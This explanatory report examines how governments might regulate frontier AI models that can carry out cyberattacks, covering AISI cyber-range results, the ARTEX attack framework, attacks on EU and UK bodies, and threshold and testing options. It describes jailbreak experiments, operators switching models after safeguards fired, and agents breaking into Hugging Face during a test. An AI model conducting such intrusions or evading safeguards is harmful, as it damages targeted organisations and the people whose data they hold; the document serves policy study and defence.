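# Regulating frontier AI models that can carry out cyberattacks

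## What these models can do, and why regulation is disputed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The strongest frontier models of 2026 can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and carry an attack through a whole simulated company network without human help. The models are dual-use because defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Governments, AI companies and security specialists disagree about whether such models need their own rules and what those rules should require.

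### How an attack works, and what a patch does

Nearly all software contains mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider do something the software should forbid, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on the machine. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability.

An attacker usually begins by examining the target from outside to learn which of its systems face the internet. The attacker then finds a vulnerability in one of them, writes or borrows an exploit, and uses it to gain a foothold. The first machine is seldom valuable in itself, and may only run a forgotten booking page. So the attacker gathers passwords and permissions there, moves to a neighbouring machine, and repeats this until they reach the systems that hold the data or keep the organisation running. They can then commit theft, extortion or sabotage.

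Some attacks need no software flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four routes, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The routes were phishing (messages that trick people into giving access away), the misuse of valid accounts, attacks on public-facing applications, and attacks on remote services.

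Software makers usually fix a vulnerability by releasing a patch, a changed version of the software without the flaw. An exploit for that flaw stops working on machines that have the patch, but other machines stay vulnerable, and attackers can study the patch to locate the flaw. People who find flaws therefore tend to practise coordinated disclosure, reporting them privately to the maker and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay. The hardest case is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know of or has had no time to fix. With no patch to install, defenders have to rely on noticing the intruder or on barriers between parts of the network.

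Much of cybersecurity is a race between attackers and defenders, and AI speeds up both. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days".

### Models, agents and harnesses

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on text and program code. Alone, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools such as a command line or a browser. The model writes a command, software called a harness runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next command. The harness also gives the model a memory and lets it try again after a failure. The same model can get much further on a task with a good harness than with a poor one, and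 further still if it can use more tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure a model's work.

Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can refuse a request, watch for abuse or shut an account. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and no one can recall the copies.

### What the tests have measured

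Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023. AISI builds ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, became the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

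By May the institute had a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of the same model. It finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. The capability rose a good deal while the product kept its name, so a rule that requires only one test before launch could miss such a change.

Both ranges were weakly defended. No defenders were monitoring them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell how the model would perform against a well-defended one.

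AISI also estimates how fast the models improve. It measures the length of hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time. It estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025, but revised this in February 2026 to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The revision implies that the task length models can handle grows by a factor of 5.9 a year, up from 2.8. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored above both curves, but AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new trend.

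The 4.7-month doubling time is less certain than it looks. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks could not show the limit of its ability. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges, so the results understate what the models can do. Still, leaving out any single model only moves the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, working with ten security professionals and using a 50% success rate.

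Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that Mythos was not a jump in capability. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he pointed to a forecast from early 2025 that models would score 87% on a well-known programming test by early 2026; Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. He also listed zero-days that AI systems had found since 2024. His evidence was partly about general programming, while AISI tested hacking, so the two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Either way, the direction of progress was visible in advance, which was Meserole's main point.

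The latest result was less expected. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported on "Zero Energy", a cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which cites the technical report. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it in its first use.

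The result needs several qualifications. AISI ran the models with their safeguards off. A configuration error let them start further inside the network than intended, though without login details. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to alarms, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is fair for budgets and harnesses, since an attacker could improve both, but the mistaken starting position gave the models an advantage.

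Irregular, an outside firm that tests models' cyber capabilities, judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on tasks that measure evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the newer models have become much better at getting through a network but hardly any better at avoiding detection. Nobody has shown that they could beat an alert security team, and the NCSC warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that they can.

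### What attackers have done

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 targets around the world, which it had detected in September. It estimated that agents running on its Claude model had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and it thought the operator was probably a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers were using a closed model on its servers, but outsiders have to take much of its account on trust.

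A year later, attackers no longer had to build their own harness. In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes how an operator gives the tool a target and an objective, and AI agents divide up the work. ARTEX has no model of its own but can connect to Claude, OpenAI's models or several others. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek family, for their ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards. According to the FBI notice summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed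 the personal information of about 67,000 people.

The developer withdrew the original in October. Copies remain, and there is a commercial version.

The European Commission appears to have been among the victims. It detected an intrusion on 22 October 2026 but made no public statement until 19 November, when Politico broke the story. That day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed an "AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available AI tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*. He said the Commission had taken several applications offline as a precaution and had since restored most of them. He would not name the tool or the attackers. He knew of no ransom demand, and he said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff "as a whole", which does not rule out a breach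 affecting some staff.

The other details come from press reports and have not been officially confirmed. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the incident-response team for the EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) relays reports of more than ten days' disruption to payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. The ARTEX claim is probably right, since CERT-EU had warned on 5 November of similar activity against EU bodies that very likely involved the tool. The AI model behind it remains publicly unknown, and for a regulator that may be the most important missing fact.

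On 27 November Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, announced disruption to some of its online services, and it later confirmed a cyberattack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government has not identified them. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC says the weaknesses involved were not new and the tools gave attackers no abilities an ordinary attacker lacked, but the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Microsoft has seen Chinese and North Korean state groups adopt ARTEX and likewise found no new attack techniques in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

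The tests and the attacks therefore point to somewhat different dangers. AISI's ranges show what the best closed models can do with their safeguards off. The attacks of autumn 2026 relied, as far as anyone has established, largely on cheaper models and familiar weaknesses. A rule aimed at the danger from the best closed models may do little about attacks like these.

### Three answers

People who want new binding rules argue first from the pace of AI development. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", and he proposed an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risk. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the firm Datactic, would go further and make transparency a condition of operating in the UK, with documented standards before a model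 goes into production. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports both views. The Zero Energy result gives them a decent argument, because the model has the capability, and the developer designs and mostly checks the precautions that keep the public from using it. A developer also bears only part of the losses when its model helps to bring down someone else's network. However, national rules have limited reach, because a British or American rule does not bind a criminal who runs a Chinese model on a rented server.

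A second camp holds that existing law is enough if governments enforce it. Breaking into a computer is already a crime in most countries, whatever tool the intruder uses, and many operators of essential services already have security duties. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, comes close to this view when he says that the tools, standards and frameworks for protection already exist and that only the urgency is new. He was talking about security practice, though, and his government is bringing in a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to toughen the rules for essential services. Meserole similarly urged Congress to build on existing channels for sharing threat information before creating new ones. But criminal law depends on catching the attacker. The Commission has named no attacker, state-backed groups can expect protection at home, and a prosecution years later would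 do little to help an organisation that lost control of its network in three hours.

The third answer is that restrictions would hurt defenders more than attackers, because hospitals and software makers would obey access rules while criminals would find copies. Attackers went on using ARTEX, for example, after its author withdrew it. Restrictions would also become less effective as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability, and it has since found a smaller gap. Meserole, who declined to advocate any particular policy, told Congress that one of the most effective responses is to make sure defenders get advanced capabilities first.

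Much of the disagreement is about what defenders would do with a head start. If a restriction keeps a capability from attackers for half a year, and software makers use the same model during that time to find and fix flaws, the restriction is worthwhile. It does much less for a small water company that installs the fixes late or never. Meserole expects attackers to turn to small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government as automation makes them worth the effort. The argument that defenders need the best models is strong against rules that keep those models from everybody, but much weaker against rules that give defenders access before others.

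### Where a rule can act

Regulation can apply at several points in the chain of events that leads to an attack like the one on the Commission. At the earliest point, a law can apply once a model's measured capability passes a threshold, much as OpenAI's own "Critical" level triggers extra precautions inside the company. A government can then require testing before release or restrict the publication of weights. Rules about users can determine who may have access to the strongest capabilities and what they must prove about themselves. Developers can also have duties for as long as they operate, including securing the weights, reporting incidents and controlling their own agents. In July 2026, agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test.

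The author of ARTEX slips between these points. Autumn-27 published a harness, trained no model, and denies any part in the attacks.

Criminal law, civil liability and international agreements cover the attack itself. Finally, governments can regulate the target by requiring organisations to patch their software, monitor their systems and disclose security failures. The British bill would give essential services 24 hours to report a serious attack.

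## Deciding which models a rule covers

Legislators who want to impose duties on developers of frontier models with offensive cyber capability must first define which models the rules cover. They can use the computing power used in training, the developer's spending or revenue, the cyber capability that evaluators measure, or the risk level that the developer assigns. The criteria that are easiest to apply are the least reliable indicators of danger, and none of the four works well for a tool like ARTEX.

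### Why cyber capability is hard to define

A rule that covers any model able to find and exploit vulnerabilities would also cover models that programmers use to check code for mistakes, because attackers rely on the same skill. In both cases, the model reads the code, finds a mistake and works out what input would trigger it. Defenders often need that input to prove to software makers that a reported flaw is real. A tester with the owner's permission goes further and runs a full exploit. Attack differs from defense only when someone runs the exploit against a machine without permission, and a model usually can't check whose machine it is.

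This difficulty was central to a dispute in June 2026, when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic believed the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model past its safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but there was no agreed scale for proving the claim right or wrong.

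Hacking skill is also hard to separate from programming skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports a strong correlation between models' general reasoning ability and their success in hacking exercises. AISI has suggested that offensive skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Three members of the Frontier Model Forum cite SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming, when they assess cyber risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

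A rule that defines the models it covers by their ability to carry out cyberattacks would cover nearly every strong coding model. Defining them by purpose would exclude those models, because their developers build them for general use, and the rule would apply mainly to the makers of penetration-testing tools.

### Training compute and money

A compute threshold covers models based on how much computation was used to train them, rather than how skilled they are. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, which a developer can count before anyone tests the model. The EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" class if training took more than 10^25 operations, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that the developer can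 try to rebut, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Developers of models in this class have had extra obligations since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from them, evaluate their models and, if necessary, restrict a model's availability.

Some strong models probably fall below the threshold of 10^25 training operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that Liu and colleagues tested, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them at a time. At that rate, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 76 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than twice the 36 trillion it used for its larger flagship, Qwen3-max.

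The compute count also leaves out most of what happens after training. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Riegler and colleagues point out that a harness uses no training compute, however much it adds to what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's risk levels, notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

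The Frontier Model Forum considers compute the easiest threshold to measure but an unreliable sign of risk. It suggests using compute only as a first filter, then comparing each model above the threshold with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. This is sensible because compute then determines only who must be ready to test, and the harder judgement about capability is based on the tests. However, a capable model below the threshold would still not have to be tested.

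Money tests are based on a developer's revenue or its spending on a model. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act uses both. An auditor can check a company's accounts, and a revenue floor spares small firms and university groups that could not afford to comply. But revenue does not measure how dangerous a model is, so a rule may cover a rich firm's harmless model and miss a much more dangerous one whose weights a small laboratory gives away. A spending threshold also catches fewer models as chips and training methods get cheaper, unless legislators keep lowering it, and neither test reflects how cheap an attack can be.

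### Measured capability

Companies that publish safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum finds that two thresholds recur. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. Evaluators call this help uplift. A model crosses the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human help.

Evaluators commonly estimate uplift with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These exercises are cheap to run and easy to score, but a model's success when working alone does not show how much it would help a beginner. A controlled trial would measure that directly by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. To test autonomy, evaluators use cyber ranges and other simulated networks.

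Developers have also not agreed on what the terms in their thresholds mean, such as how much help is "significant" or what counts as a well-defended target. They give their models different tools in testing, which makes scores hard to compare across companies. The Forum considered basing thresholds on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, but judged that nobody can yet estimate those reliably. Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. This is easier to test than "significant uplift", but someone still has to build a realistic network and keep it up to date.

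Tests also go out of date quickly. In a report that covered models available up to January 2026, Liu and colleagues found that models consistently failed hacking exercises that needed long planning. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen test material during training, a problem known as contamination. It built a replacement from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it used two previously unknown flaws. A test written into law would also need regular replacement, and each new version would have to stay secret until use.

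Even a good test can mislead if evaluators run it too few times. Suppose a law covered every model that completes a standard cyber range in at least half its runs. Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's ranges in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. Ten runs are too few to show whether the true success rate, meaning the share of successes over a very large number of runs, is above or below half in either case. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10.

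Both intervals include 50%, so ten runs are too few to tell whether either checkpoint is above or below the threshold. They are also too few to show that the later checkpoint was better at this range, because two equally good models would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later checkpoint's success on the second range, Cooling Tower, is stronger evidence of improvement.

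More runs would fix much of this. If a model kept succeeding 30% of the time, 30 runs would be just enough to bring the whole interval below 50%. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 30 runs would total less than $13,000. Fewer runs are enough when the results are extreme. For example, 12 successes in 12 runs would indicate a true rate above about 74%.

The rule would also have to specify how many attempts count, since an attacker needs only one success. A model with a 30% chance of success per run has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent runs (1 − 0.7³), so it would be below a 50% threshold on one attempt but above it on three. Real attempts on the same network are not fully independent, because the barrier that stopped one run may well stop the next, so 66% is probably too high. The small sample also makes the estimate uncertain, since three successes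 in ten runs are compatible with a three-attempt figure anywhere between about 19% and 96%.

### The developers' own levels

Lawmakers could rely on the levels that developers already use instead of writing their own test. OpenAI's levels are the most instructive because the company has placed models at each of the top two.

OpenAI classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The next level, Critical, covers a model that can, with tools but no human intervention, develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems. It also covers a model that can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level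 goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones. In its 2025 framework, it committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI's models moved up these levels within a year. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. On 1 September, Astra became the first model it placed at that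 level.

The decision rested largely on expert-led tests. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. These are serious results, though a browser and an operating system fall short of "many" critical systems. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but this does not contradict the label, because a model can meet the definition by writing exploits even if it cannot complete a whole attack. To its credit, OpenAI chose the stricter label when the evidence was debatable.

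OpenAI also decides what the label requires. In August it paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls and let other work continue. This fell short of the halt in the 2025 framework, unless the new controls supplied the missing specification. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework by August 2026.

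The levels can still affect what a developer does. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a safety review before each new stage of development, and says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. But a law that simply adopted the developer's levels would let the developer change which models the law covers.

It would also set different thresholds for different companies. As of January 2026, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for instance by discovering chains of zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Google DeepMind's "Cyber uplift level 1" covered a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Neither company quantified its threshold. Microsoft has a Critical level like OpenAI's,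 but a model can reach Microsoft's by meaningfully helping a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities. OpenAI might well classify such a model as High instead.

All these levels are designed for very large harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The ARTEX attacks fell far below that threshold. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers also have not settled how to treat a model that gives modest help to a great many novices, who together might overwhelm defenders.

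### Is the capability in the model?

Riegler and colleagues make a more basic objection to capability thresholds. They argue that common tests overstate harm and attribute to the model work that the harness does, and they ran an experiment to test each claim.

For the first, the researchers set up five copies of a very small open-weight model, with 1.2 billion parameters, to work as a team to get forbidden answers out of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The copies shared a record of what had worked, and the system varied and recombined the best attempts over 15 rounds. Each target faced 225 attacks, which sought a phishing email and instructions for explosives and for breaking into a computer. The two targets then graded each other's answers, a common way to score such tests.

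Automatic grading put the attack success rate at 60.9% for GPT-4o and 40.0% for Claude. A person then read every answer graded as a success and kept only those with concrete, usable steps for causing harm, which lowered the rates to 45.8% for GPT-4o and zero for Claude. Much of the difference between the automatic and human results arose because GPT-4o, which did the automatic grading, often graded Claude's neatly structured refusals as compliance. A purchasing rule that excluded any model with an automatically graded jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models, although only GPT-4o had produced usable harmful material.

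One person did all the reading in a single pass and kept no record of individual decisions, so the exact figures are less reliable than the gap between the models. Three automated graders using a published scoring scheme found the same gap but put Claude at between 1.9% and 11.6%, so the "zero" figure depends on what one counts. Both target models were out of date by mid-2026.

The second experiment used a program of about 550 lines with nine planted vulnerabilities. The small model worked inside a pipeline that also searched the code for suspicious patterns, ran the program on hand-written test inputs and checked for memory errors. The full pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a consumer laptop, almost entirely because of its conventional software. When the researchers switched off the hand-made parts, the model could not trigger any of the flaws, though it pointed to the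 right line for two.

The researchers admit that the perfect score proves little, because they had tuned their pipeline on these same nine flaws through five versions. An early version had read the answers from comments in the code. They rely instead on the drop from nine to none with the same model and the same program. They also cite work on much larger systems. On a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, the same model scored from 20% to 80% depending on its harness. AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses, used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a widely used browser, though it needed 192 graphics processors for a week.

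Riegler and colleagues conclude from this that whoever assembles the harness should have a duty to assess what the whole system can do. The AI Act has roles for providers, deployers, distributors and importers, but a harness builder fits none of them neatly. The duty would apply to evaluators, purchasers and others who publish or rely on capability figures, though Riegler and colleagues do not expect criminals to comply.

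The best reply is that the model still matters a great deal at the frontier. The small model had almost no ability of its own, so the harness had to supply nearly everything. Riegler and colleagues never varied the size of the model and concede that they cannot tell whether a larger one would have closed the gap unaided. On Zero Energy, the newer models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The jailbreak experiment measured how well models refuse, and its grading problem does not arise on a cyber range, where an agent either reaches its target or does not.

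Because any single test has weaknesses, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence before deciding that a model has crossed a threshold, and to ask whether the model does much better than the tools attackers already have. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that uses the same comparison and scores a finding at zero if a public tool can readily produce the same result.

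A developer's test shows only what its own harness brought out, and someone else may bring out more. If nobody can establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities, restricting the model is also a reasonable precaution. Riegler and colleagues accept this, and call access restrictions necessary but not sufficient. Their case is strong on how evaluators should report results, but it does not justify dropping model thresholds. A defender of those thresholds might add that good harnesses take expertise to build. Riegler and colleagues answer that well-resourced attackers have the expertise, and that everyone else can use a harness once someone publishes it. ARTEX supported the second point within weeks of its release.

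The code of practice for the EU's AI Act did not specify how to test models. The Commission's AI Office has now set up a consortium to standardise adversarial testing, software vulnerability discovery and the evaluation of offensive cyber capability. The consulting firm Capgemini leads the consortium, which also includes the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, France's national measurement laboratory. Capgemini will model emerging threats, develop evaluation tools and carry out assessments on request. ITPro describes this as the EU's first attempt to standardise such tests for frontier models, and says it could lead to mandatory audits before release.

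A shared harness and a fixed number of runs would make results comparable between companies. The consortium will also need evaluators who are free to improvise, because a determined attacker could get more out of a model than fixed tests would reveal. Relying on private consultancies should let the consortium update its tests faster than a public body could, but it also makes independence from the industry important. The AI For Developing Countries Forum, a non-profit, has already warned of regulatory capture.

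### Three systems, four tests

The table applies each test to a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, a strong open-weight model, and ARTEX. OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, but it is very unlikely to be below 10^25 operations.

| Test | Closed frontier model | Strong open-weight model | Attack tool such as ARTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Sometimes; efficient models can fall below the line | No; its developer trained no model |
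| Money spent or earned | Yes | Depends on the size of the developer | No, while the tool is free or earns little |
| Measured cyber capability | Yes, if evaluators test it thoroughly | Yes, once it reaches the line and someone tests it | Only together with a particular model |
| Developer's own risk level | Yes, if the developer has levels and applies them | Only if the developer has levels | No |

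The capability test works best, and it is the only one that applies to ARTEX at all. Regulators could test ARTEX with a model attached, but it accepts models from at least six families, and each new one changes what the tool can do without ARTEX's developer doing anything. Shivam reports that CERT-EU found ARTEX does not technically enforce the boundaries an operator sets, so whether its agents stay within them depends on the configuration and the model. Naming ARTEX in a law would not help much either, because it is only the best known of many such tools, according to WOKV's *What is ARTEX*.

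Capability thresholds can also miss the models that attackers choose. The security firm Check Point examined ten exposed ARTEX installations and, like the FBI, found DeepSeek's models most often. Three had American models configured. The only safeguards Check Point saw triggered were those of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). A threshold set at Astra's level would not cover those replacements, and one low enough to include them would also cover many ordinary coding models.

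## Government testing before release

Governments can test each new model before release rather than rely on the developer's own ratings. The United States and Britain both do this by agreement with developers, but neither legally requires companies to wait for the results before releasing a model. Four bills in Congress would require outside testing and give officials some power to stop a release.

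### How a test works

The developer first gives testers access to a finished or nearly finished model, usually through its own servers so that the weights stay inside the company. For cyber tests, it often supplies a version without the safeguards that make the public product refuse harmful requests. The technology blog stephenvantran (2026) reports that American developers do this for government testers, and AISI also ran Zero Energy with safeguards off. Testers want to know what the model can do without safeguards because safeguards can fail, and a thief who stole the weights could remove them.

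Testers also need to know how the developer trained the model, how the model performed in the developer's own tests, and who will get access to it. Without that information, they might not notice, for example, that the training data included their test material.

Testers then connect the model to a harness and run it through hacking exercises and cyber ranges, preferably many times. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace, 30 runs of the Zero Energy range would take about 53 days in sequence, or a few days if copies of the model ran in parallel. Preparing the range took AISI much longer, at five months, so a government that wants an answer within a month would need to have its ranges ready before the model arrives.

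The testers report to the developer, and sometimes to other agencies or the public. The result is seldom a simple pass or fail. If the testers find that a model can take over a small company network, for example, someone must decide whether the safeguards are good enough and whether everyone should have access. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer makes that decision and can strengthen the safeguards, limit access, postpone the release or go ahead regardless. A law can give the decision to an official instead.

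### The American order of June 2026

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration launched it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The government renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026, but the name CAISI is still common. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the centre test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to longform.social's *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026).

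President Trump added to existing policy on 2 June 2026 by issuing Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that he had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive. The final order reflects the same concern, rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening paragraph (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

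The order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not set a numerical threshold for which models qualify. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it instructs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities and to use it to set the threshold. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to the test. But it also means that developers cannot determine for themselves whether their models are covered, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat all companies alike.

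Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Trusted partners are organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the government's access comes with conditions on intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

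That part of the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A company does not breach the order by refusing the test, or by releasing a model after a bad result. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) nevertheless advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

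### Does the White House decide on releases?

The order gave agencies 60 days to act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), so their deadline was 1 August. Most of the work took place in private. On 1 July the Financial Times reported advanced talks between the White House and the developers, and by 27 July the developers were commenting on a draft of the standards. The public had seen no draft by the end of the month, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The administration was also considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

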